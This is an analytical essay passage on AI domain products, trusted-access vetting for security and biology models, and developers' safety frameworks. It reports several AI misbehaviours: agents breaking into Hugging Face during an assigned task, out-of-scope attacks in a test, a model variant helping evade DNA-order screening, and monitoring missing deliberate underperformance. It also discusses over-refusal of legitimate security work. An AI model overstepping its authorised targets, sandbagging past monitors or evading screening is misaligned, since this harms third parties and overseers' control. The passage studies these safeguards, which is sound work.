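Adding the finance categories to the filters' instructions didn't solve the problem. Google's ShieldGemma caught 35% of unsafe requests, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, the rate Gehrmann and colleagues use as an illustration, ShieldGemma would block more than 9,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one it caught, too many for a bank to keep using it. OpenAI and Anthropic use their own classifiers, which may do much better, but the companies would need to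 show that with finance requests.

The choice of filter can also distort a study of fraud. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers to questions about fraud and scams, while another filter, WildGuard, flagged 16.2% of the same answers. A reviewer who used only ShieldGemma would conclude that the models almost never helped with fraud.

A finance product probably gives little extra help to outsiders and more to dishonest employees, mainly because of the data it can reach. A bank can limit that risk by setting permissions, keeping logs and requiring a second person to approve payments. Employees who know about the logs may also be less inclined to attempt misuse.

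### False and abusive court filings

Error and misuse are especially easy to confuse in law. If a model invents a court decision and a lawyer cites it in a filing without checking, the model has made an error and the lawyer has been careless. If the lawyer knows the decision doesn't exist and cites it anyway, that is misuse. A well-researched lawsuit is also misuse if the lawyer knows it is baseless and files it only to wear down the other side.

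A legal search index gives a model real decisions to draw on, so it should invent fewer cases, and honest lawyers will make fewer embarrassing mistakes. But the same index helps a dishonest lawyer make a hopeless claim look credible by citing real authorities, and a judge will need longer to recognize that it has no merit.

A general model can already draft a passable legal complaint, so a specialized product probably mainly increases the volume. If it cuts the drafting time from three hours to 20 minutes, a debt collector can file nine times as many claims with the same staff. Each defendant still has to find a lawyer or risk losing by default. The damage from one claim is usually limited, since a court can dismiss it and punish the lawyer, but thousands of small claims can do a lot of harm before any court notices the pattern. The extra claims increase N in the formula, even though the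 number of dishonest people hasn't changed.

Selling to law firms provides some protection against misuse because lawyers can lose their licences. Anthropic's open-source legal plugin isn't limited to lawyers, but it is mostly instructions, so it gives a dishonest user less help than an index or a connector would. Letting a product file documents directly with a court would increase the risk, because it would save a dishonest user another step and an unauthorised action by the model could start a lawsuit.

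### Biological misuse and life-science products

Misuse in biology could do so much damage that even a tiny chance of it succeeding matters. Biology also has the clearest public comparison between a domain product and the general model behind it.

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology and drug discovery, by training GPT-5.5 further. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", which GPT-5.5 may decline, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers to prevent misuse. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research and can control who uses the model. OpenAI monitors their use and can withdraw access, but it chose not to run automated monitors that block dangerous answers in real time.

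The extra training seems to have added only a moderate amount of skill. On a test of laboratory work, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge biological danger. The exception was a virology test, and OpenAI says it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing per answer as GPT-5.5, did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some areas. A user could therefore get some of the added skill by using more computing instead, provided that the model did not refuse to answer.

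The biggest change is therefore probably the model's greater willingness to answer. A vetted scientist gets answers that the general service would withhold. If one of those answers is dangerous, OpenAI may find out only afterwards, when banning the customer can't undo what they have learned. For requests that are clearly about weapons, the model's trained refusal is the main safeguard at the time of the request.

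A trained refusal can disappear between versions of a model. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, including a variant with the system-level biological classifiers turned off. In one test, SecureBio asked for help getting dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' checks. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request without the classifiers, but this variant refused only 2.1%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio points out that the same advice could still work for the dangerous sequence.

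SecureBio reported the problem four days after it received access. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused all of the requests. The versions with full safeguards had already been blocking them, so nobody on the ordinary service was exposed to this fault. A customer whose trusted access came with the classifiers switched off would have depended on the trained refusals that failed. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a different model, and there is no evidence that it had the same fault, but it depends on trained refusals in much the same way.

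This makes it hard to justify the omission of test results for abilities outside biology from the Rosalind system card. OpenAI left them out because they were comparable to GPT-5.5's and the model had received the same safety training. The research on harmless training suggests that a model can become less safe in areas its new training didn't cover. OpenAI may well have checked for this, but customers can't see the results.

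The number of users has also grown. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence. The product left its preview on 11 September and became available worldwide to eligible organisations (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). A plan for university laboratories followed on 15 October (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Universities do much of the most valuable research, but students and visitors come and go, so a laboratory has to keep its list of authorised users up to date. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a broader set of danger tests for the next version, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

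Anthropic separates access to its scientific tools from permission to use them for riskier work. Claude Science, which combines research software and databases, is open to ordinary paying subscribers, as Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*. Anthropic offers looser biology safeguards on Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models through a separate programme for verified life scientists. It was already exempting some manually vetted users from its output classifiers in May 2025.

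With this arrangement, a reviewer can assess each change separately. Claude Science makes biological work easier for many people, but if the usual screening applies, it shouldn't raise the share of dangerous requests that Claude completes. The verification programme raises that share for a much smaller group. OpenAI's Rosalind changes the model's skill, its refusals and its customers at once, so it's harder to tell which change matters most. OpenAI could make the comparison much easier by giving the same dual-use requests to GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards and to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as customers receive it, and publishing how many each completes.

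## Deciding who gets access: security models

In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic lift some restrictions for scientists they have vetted. They do the same for security professionals, and have published much more about who gets that access and what it changes.

### Why defenders and attackers ask for the same help

A company may test its server's security by paying someone to try to break in. The tester looks for a flaw, writes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and runs it to see how far an intruder could get. A criminal would take the same steps without the owner's permission. A model usually can't tell from a request whether the owner has agreed. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes this point about people who ask a model to look for flaws in code they describe as their own. They may want to fix the code or attack a system that runs it.

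Criminals can falsely claim to have permission, just as legitimate testers can truthfully claim it. Trained refusals and classifiers respond mostly to the text they receive, so a setting strict enough to stop a criminal will often stop a tester too. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company was being deliberately conservative and might route some legitimate security work away from the model. Two months later, Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models in general.

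These refusals may well slow honest testers more than criminals. A criminal can switch to an open-weight model, while a bank's security team may be limited to software the bank has approved.

Both kinds of mistake do more harm as models improve. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models scored 27% on exercises from hacking competitions in August 2025 and 76% that November. A developer with a model that capable needs information beyond the request, such as who the customer is and what work they do.

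### OpenAI's tiers, February to November 2026

OpenAI began collecting that information in February 2026 with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government document, which the company Persona processes, according to Willison (2026). In return, the safeguards interrupted their security work less often. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

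In April OpenAI added more tiers and said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that it shouldn't decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and promised objective criteria that it could increasingly automate. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also gave the model to government institutes in the United States and Britain that test the capabilities and safeguards of such models.

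The table shows how the levels and checks changed over the year.

| Month in 2026 | Access level | What the customer gets | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber | A general model with fewer interruptions | Identity check for individuals |
| April | Highest Trusted Access tier | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Further proof that the applicant is a genuine defender |
| May | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | The general model with looser screening of defensive work | Vetting and a login that resists phishing |
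| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber preview | A retrained, more permissive model, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification and extra account controls |
| August | Daybreak Blue | General models, including GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level security screening | Identity check, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations |
| August | Daybreak Red | Retrained models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber | The same kinds of checks, for teams that do advanced testing |
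| November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber | Separate approval, with requests from approved networks by default |

OpenAI tightened account security because a criminal who steals a vetted tester's account doesn't need to pass the vetting. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection. From 1 September, every individual in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. Organisations using Trusted Access could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing.

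OpenAI's criteria are less objective than its April announcement suggested. According to an OpenAI help page, the access it approves depends on identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Somebody has to judge whether a small consultancy meets that last criterion, whereas an automated check can compare a face with a passport photo. The criterion probably favours large, well-known companies.

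Access also spreads through customers. In August OpenAI began letting companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products and use them in work for clients. Those companies know more than OpenAI does about who benefits from the model, so the quality of OpenAI's vetting depends on theirs.

OpenAI has usually given its newest security model to a few customers first and then to more. GPT-5.5-Cyber went from a preview in May to a full release in June (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August but didn't open it to every Daybreak Red customer until November, when it launched GPT-6 Cyber. It planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber to all of those customers within weeks.

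Vetting customers can't prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while pursuing a task OpenAI had assigned. GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. To test this, it gave the model difficult assignments surrounded by other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations by the new model. These results come from one test that OpenAI designed, and real networks have less obvious boundaries.

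### What the August 2026 figures measure

OpenAI's best evidence about the effect of its tiers is its internal test of advanced security requests, such as those about combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login. The full results from OpenAI include an older retrained model, GPT-5.5-Cyber:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
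| GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber in Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside checks from Sol added only half a percentage point, while retraining it added another 93.

The comparison leaves out a fourth combination, GPT-5.6-Cyber with the ordinary safeguards on. Those safeguards might block many of the requests that the retrained model would otherwise answer. If so, a customer would need both the retrained model and looser safeguards to get those answers, and a stolen copy of the retrained weights would be much more dangerous than the same model behind OpenAI's screening.

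Of the two retrained models, the older one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, failed to complete 42.7% of the requests, more than eight times the rate for its successor. OpenAI says it was responding to researchers who kept running into refusals.

The test covers only the riskier part of security work, so Daybreak Blue may still be useful for other tasks. Blue removes the outside screening, which may have been the main obstacle in jobs such as investigating a break-in or checking a repair. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not whether its answer works.

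Other tests show much smaller differences in ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on an open-ended test of finding flaws and writing reports, which OpenAI attributes to the retrained model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test, in which more of the target's defences stayed on and each model could take 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

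The Next Web concluded that the retrained model is better at the narrow offensive task but "not uniformly better at the job around it". A defender who mainly writes clear reports for programmers might reasonably choose Blue even if Red were available. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. In the earlier expected-harm formula, retraining changed the share of requests the model completes far more than the chance that a completed request succeeds.

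Customers may not notice whether a model has become more skilled or just refuses less often. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He credited both better reasoning and fewer refusals. A model that completes a long investigation without refusing partway through can look much more capable than its predecessors, even if its skill has hardly changed.

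The extra skill may be modest in the newest model too. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, but Riley reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger.

### Anthropic's selection for Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much narrower programme. On 7 April 2026, a week before OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards good enough to block the most dangerous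 uses.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to examine their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

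Anthropic selected partners based on the damage that an attack on them could do. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with more from fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

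This is a sensible way to allocate a small number of places, because repairing a widely used operating system protects millions of people, far more than repairing one company's payroll program would. But the criterion leaves out most potential victims. A regional hospital, for example, may run software that no Glasswing partner maintains but that criminals can still attack.

It also gave Anthropic a lot of influence over other businesses. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, while it had no formal application programme. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Early access presumably helped them find flaws before competitors could, even if Anthropic chose them only for their ability to protect customers.

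### Flaws found faster than fixed

By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Fixing a flaw can take much longer than finding it because programmers have to understand the flaw, change the code without breaking something else, and get users to install the new version.

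A separate public dashboard covers flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 reported and 629 fixed (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
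| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Still unfixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the number left unfixed almost tripled. Maintainers fixed about 23 a week over this period. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The actual time may differ because fixes lag behind reports and maintainers can reasonably leave minor flaws until later. Still, the backlog shows that giving more people a model that finds flaws won't by itself make software safer at the same rate.

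Many findings also wait for outside review before they reach maintainers. Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed about one in six. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they checked as real, including flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix. That rate doesn't cover the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without the same independent check, almost two-thirds of all those it reported.

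Anthropic revised three of its totals downward between October and November, including the number of flaws reported. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many findings were duplicates and that the company had withdrawn some. The May total may also have included duplicates, so the comparison with May is approximate.

In response to Anthropic's first progress report, security researcher Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and disputed the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also objected that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without providing the details. The dashboard supports his point about repairs, but it can't establish whether Mythos is better at finding flaws, because it combines findings from several Claude models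 and doesn't show whether a competitor's model would have found the same ones.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, also found that Anthropic's public ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after the dashboard's launch, although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. The delay before Anthropic publishes details may explain part of the difference. In a review after five months, VulnCheck still found many discrepancies in the published data, although it called tools like Claude "incredibly valuable" for discovering flaws.

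Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that maintainers haven't repaired, since criminals could exploit the flaws. Its ledger instead gives each finding a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the record. The hash can show that a finding existed on a certain date, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the flaw was important before the details are published.

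### How accurate vetting has to be

A calculation like the earlier one for expected harm can show how few bad customers a developer can afford to admit. Suppose that 100 bad actors each make one advanced request to a general model that completes 1.5% of such requests. On average they get

100 × 0.015 = 1.5 completed requests.

Now suppose that a developer also vets 5,000 accounts for a retrained model that completes 95% of these requests, and that five of the accounts belong to bad actors. If each makes one request, they get

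5 × 0.95 = 4.75 completed requests.

In this example, only 0.1% of the accounts that pass vetting are bad, yet the programme produces more than three times as many harmful answers as the general model. To keep the programme's total below 1.5 harmful answers, the developer could admit at most 1.5 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.58 bad accounts on average, or about one in every 3,200 admitted. The completion rates come from OpenAI's August test, and the numbers of users are invented.

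The required accuracy depends heavily on those invented numbers. If the programme grows tenfold to 50,000 accounts and the general model still has 100 bad actors, the developer can tolerate only one bad account in about 32,000, so vetting must be ten times as accurate to keep misuse at the same level. If the programme stays at 5,000 accounts but the general model has 10,000 bad actors, the limit is one in 32.

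These limits apply to admitted accounts, so the screening a developer needs also depends on the share of applicants who are malicious. If one applicant in 100 were malicious and the developer admitted every honest one, it would have to reject about 97% of the malicious ones to meet the limit of one in 3,200. Checking passports wouldn't achieve that, since a criminal with a clean record can hold a genuine passport. Proof of past security work or an employer's confirmation would help more. Stolen accounts also count towards the limit, which is a strong argument for OpenAI's hardware keys.

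A programme that falls below the limit can still do harm, but it causes less misuse than the general model already does. The developer also has to consider what honest customers gain. Compared with the general model, the 4,995 honest accounts get about 4,670 more requests completed per round, and the five bad ones get almost five more. The programme does more good than harm only if the damage from an extra harmful answer is less than 999 times the benefit of an extra answer to an honest customer. That seems likely for a tool that tests a small website, but much less certain for one that could help shut down a power grid.

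The 95% figure probably overstates what an obvious criminal would get, because OpenAI's monitoring may catch them and its model may refuse openly malicious requests. A careful criminal who presents the work as an authorised test could get close to 95%. Monitoring can still limit how long this lasts. Over ten rounds, the 100 people using the general model would get 15 completed requests. The five vetted accounts would pass that total in their fourth round, so the developer would have to close them by the end of the third to keep them below it.

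### Broad access or narrow access

The best argument for broad access is that almost every organisation has software to defend. Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. An organisation still waiting for approval by then would have to defend itself with its old tools against better-equipped attackers.

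OpenAI gives another reason in its report on GPT-5.6. Its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access should help defenders more than attackers. This reasoning supports Daybreak Blue better than Daybreak Red, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to get better at writing exploits. OpenAI also expects the defenders' opportunity to narrow as offensive abilities improve.

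Narrow access leaves the developer with fewer accounts to watch and gives important defenders time to act before others have the same abilities. The value of that time depends on how many flaws people repair during it, and the open-source figures are discouraging. Glasswing's corporate partners may have done better, since they can assign their own programmers to the work, but the dashboard doesn't cover their private code.

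The repair backlog is also a reason to give some applicants access before others. A stranger who scans a volunteer's project and sends another 50 reports may make the volunteer's job harder, whereas a company that scans its own code and has staff to fix it can repair each flaw it finds. Developers could therefore give priority to applicants who can make repairs, or pay for repairs elsewhere. In August Anthropic announced a further $35 million in credits for open-source security. One of the main purposes is to repair flaws in widely used projects.

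Money affects both approaches. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI security will nearly double this year to $51.3 billion, and describes security as important to growing OpenAI's business sales. OpenAI therefore earns more by approving more customers. Anthropic's narrower start may have cost it sales, though Glasswing also brought publicity and relationships with some of the world's largest software companies.

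Price can exclude defenders who pass the vetting. Once the Glasswing credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and other support to protect essential services. A small water company might benefit more from a subsidy and someone to explain the results than from a more permissive model.

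By October the two companies' programmes looked much more alike. Anthropic expanded its vetting scheme into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. Each tier includes Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that vary with the work. The following details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
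|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic's evidence requirements are more specific than the factors on OpenAI's help page. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Unknown firms can therefore qualify, and they can see what to prepare. Red Team applicants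 must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Anthropic also checks how customers pass the model's abilities on to others. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a vetted firm's customers write their own requests to the model. This prevents a situation that the worked example ignores, in which one honest customer gives thousands of unvetted people access to the model.

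The companies still loosen their restrictions in different ways. Anthropic mainly adjusts the safeguards around its models, while OpenAI also sells retrained models. Anthropic's approach is simpler, but it works only if the model itself doesn't refuse the work, and Sol mostly refused in OpenAI's August test.

OpenAI and Google have also become more selective about who gets their most capable models. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for hacking ability and gave it first to a small group, despite its earlier objections to picking winners. Shao reports that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without security restrictions. The evidence supports giving broad access to general models for ordinary defence and applying much stricter checks to models that readily write exploits. Most defenders need help with ordinary defence, and OpenAI's tests show that a general model can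 do parts of that work better.

Some customers can benefit from the most dangerous model without using it directly. In August Anthropic began running Claude Security, its code-scanning product, on Claude Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, and says a person must approve every repair.

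A criminal could still download popular open-source software, submit it as their own and get a useful list of its flaws. They would then have to turn a flaw into a working attack, perhaps with another company's model. Claude Security therefore has to check who controls the code as well as who is asking about it. Control is hard to establish for open-source code because anyone may copy it.

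## Applying a developer's safety framework to a domain version

Claude Security and GPT-5.6-Cyber start from general models that their developers had already tested for severe risks. Each developer's safety framework determines whether it has to assess such a version again before selling it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework, but none has a separate rule for domain products, so the answer has to come from wording meant for models in general.

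### What triggers a new assessment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was still using the framework's definition of Critical in September 2026. It applies the framework to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how a release could lead to severe harm and how well the protections would prevent it.

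The rule applies to deployments, so the same weights can need a new assessment if OpenAI offers them under different conditions. The rule's examples include letting customers train a model further and adding "significant new features". Such a change counts only if it makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable", which leaves a lot to judgement.

OpenAI also partly exempts fine-tuned models from extra safety measures. The exemption ordinarily applies if the original model fell below High and nobody has reason to expect a significant gain in ability. It probably mattered more in 2025. OpenAI now rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, so the exemption doesn't cover fine-tuned versions of either.

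Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage important work, and automated AI research. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

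Anthropic may analyse similar models together. The part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) on sabotage concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, and covers all the others in about a page. A trained variant only slightly more capable than its parent might get a sentence in such a report, months after customers began using it.

If Anthropic loosens a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it has to track and report any noteworthy change, generally in the next report. But its planned protections against weapons misuse already include classifier exemptions for trusted users, so exempting a vetted biologist follows the plan. The idea goes back at least to October 2024, when Anthropic described vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who need different safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

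The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model externally. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Both conditions depend on what the model can do, so it isn't clear that removing a safeguard would require a new assessment.

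The table applies the three texts to the changes a developer might make. The entries are inferences from the texts' wording, because none of the companies has published such a list.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Only if new features or conditions make the existing reports out of date | No separate analysis, since the model is the same | Probably not, unless it adds meaningful new capabilities |
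| Trained variant | Yes, if it could reach a threshold whose risks the existing safeguards don't address | At launch only if significantly more capable, otherwise in the next Risk Report | Yes, if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |
| Looser safeguards | Yes, if the existing Safeguards Report no longer fits | Disclosure of noteworthy changes, usually afterwards | Unclear |

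### Who decides

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. It also reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the danger anyway. The officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, which is probably how a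 large deal with one industry would reach the people responsible for catastrophic risk.

These arrangements work only if someone raises the question. A product team that considers its new connector trivial may never ask the Safety Advisory Group about it, and neither company has published a checklist that would require it to ask.

Anthropic has also loosened its commitments under the policy. In the first version, it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since the February 2026 rewrite, it has separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It can still pause voluntarily, and on 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety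 and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). That pause doesn't necessarily stop the company from building domain products on the models it already sells.

### Astra's Critical rating and delay

OpenAI said in August 2026 that its next general model, Astra, might reach a Critical rating for hacking, and slowed its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is rated Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

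Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that began when a browser opened a file and ended with commands running on the computer itself. It also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system.

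Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's actual halt was partial. It paused some training for two weeks, which it attributes to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra, restarting the main one on 28 August.

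OpenAI announced in a single post that it had rated Astra Critical and had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra was therefore never publicly rated Critical without approved safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework ever required a complete halt.

They also can't tell how good the safeguards had to be. OpenAI required the safeguards to robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out the attacks in the Critical definition, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It set no threshold for meeting either requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for High models.

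OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. It also monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever an outside customer's task uses tools, and can stop work that looks unauthorised.

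OpenAI found that this monitoring could miss deliberate underperformance when Astra was instructed to do badly on a test without being noticed. This matters for the rating system because a capability test is informative only if the model is trying. OpenAI's framework addresses the problem by allowing a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored. There is no sign that Astra underperformed in its hacking tests, where its results were strong.

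Astra's Critical rating didn't stop OpenAI from releasing it to the public on 3 September, but it did lead the company to hold back the model's advanced security abilities. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and Daybreak Blue customers were to get them next. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

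### A legal configuration of an assessed model

Astra for Law, released two weeks later, looks like an easy case because it is a configuration of Astra, and a better index of court decisions doesn't help with hacking, weapons or AI research. The reports on Astra should still apply, and repeating the hacking tests would waste effort. Anthropic's policy leads to the same result for its legal plugins, since instructions don't create a new model.

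The terms of sale could matter more than the index, because eligible law firms can get zero data retention. OpenAI relies partly on detecting misuse afterwards and on following suspicious activity across several conversations. Zero retention may leave those safeguards with less data, although classifiers can still act during a conversation. If OpenAI's Safeguards Report on Astra assumed that the company would store records, a version without them is a changed deployment, even though its purpose is harmless. A criminal who stole a lawyer's login would reach the same model as everyone else, perhaps with less chance of detection. OpenAI may have allowed for this, but it hasn't published the report.

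### GPT-5.6-Cyber and its missing system card

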